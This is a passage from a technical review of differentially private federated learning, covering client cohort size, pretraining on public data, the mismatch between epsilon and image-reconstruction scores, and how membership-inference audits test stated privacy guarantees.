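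In Varsani's runs, using 20 clients per round instead of 10 raised the best accuracy in the first 40 rounds from 57.08% to 60.51%. At the same z, a cohort only 5% larger reduces the noise as much as the optimal schedule did in the worked example from Biccari and Song's theory, as long as enough new clients are available.

Pretraining on public data can improve accuracy far more than changing the clipping method. Bao and Bindschaedler's network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.56% accuracy without privacy to 42.45% at ε = 1. A larger network pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, fell only from 98.32% to 97.83%. This comparison overstates the benefit of pretraining, because better methods reached 60.88% without it. Still, a method pretrained only on images generated by random processes reached 72.48%. By contrast, five clipping methods in Wei and colleagues'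 test differed by less than one point.

ImageNet resembles CIFAR-10, but hospital data may not resemble any public dataset. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves for a simple type of network that the error after private fine-tuning grows as the public and private data become less alike. Beyond some point, pretraining does worse than training from scratch.

*Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) reports tests on tabular data, measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one. Pretraining on public data raised AUC from 0.65 to 0.76 on one dataset and from 0.74 to 0.75 on another. Pretraining is probably the best option for a small group of hospitals, but they have to test the benefit on their own kind of data.

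### Why ε and image scores do not convert

Outpost, SVDefense, NODE and Aegis report how well certain attacks reconstruct images, while most of the other schemes report an ε. No formula converts one into the other. ε limits every attack, while an LPIPS or SSIM score describes how well one attack recovered one set of images. Pruning's score, for example, worsened sharply once the attacker took the defence into account.

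The two measures also concern different harms. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a one in a million chance that a particular image is the client's. At ε = 10, ignoring δ, an update can raise this to at most about 2%. But if the attacker wants to know whether a known patient was in the data and starts at 50%, an update with the same ε can make them nearly certain. So a weak ε can still limit reconstruction, but a good image score doesn't show that membership is protected.

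To compare a mask with noise, a researcher can tune both to the same accuracy and attack each with methods designed for that defence. The noise also has an ε, which the researcher can report separately.

### What auditing adds

A privacy audit tests a stated ε by attacking the system. The auditor trains many models, including a certain record in about half of them, and an attacker guesses for each model whether the record was there. Let FP be the share of false alarms and FN the share of missed detections. Xiang and colleagues give the bound that these rates imply:

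$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}}$$

The same holds with FP and FN exchanged. If the result exceeds the stated ε, the guarantee is false. If it is lower, either the system leaks less than the guarantee allows or the attack was weak. Xiang and colleagues audited the tuning process in this way. Under the most realistic attacker, tuning leaked hardly more than a single training run, and even under their strongest attacker the leakage was far below the general bound.

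Dwivedi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Mechanisms in Machine Learning*, attacked a small network trained on synthetic records under several privacy budgets. Their attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's output for it exceeds a threshold. Its accuracy stayed close to the 50% of random guessing, so they concluded that the defence is strong. In their worked example, z = 1.2, a sampling rate of 1% and 1,000 steps give ε ≈ 1.63 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An ideal attack could reach 84% accuracy at that budget, so a result near 50% cannot show whether the true ε is 1.63 or much larger.

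Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 1% of the training records and raises a false alarm for one in 10,000 outside records. Its average accuracy is only 50.5%, but the formula gives ε ≥ 4.6. Auditors therefore look at attacks with very few false alarms, which takes many trials. If they see no false alarms in 30,000 trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one in 10,000.

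Audits can also compare two systems that have the same ε. Hu and colleagues, cited by Bao and Bindschaedler, found that models with identical guarantees can leak quite different amounts depending on their training settings. An audit of an adaptive scheme has to give the attacker everything the scheme reveals, including noise levels, thresholds and the positions of zeros. For instance, an attacker who sees only the finished model would probably miss the flaw in LaDP-FL.
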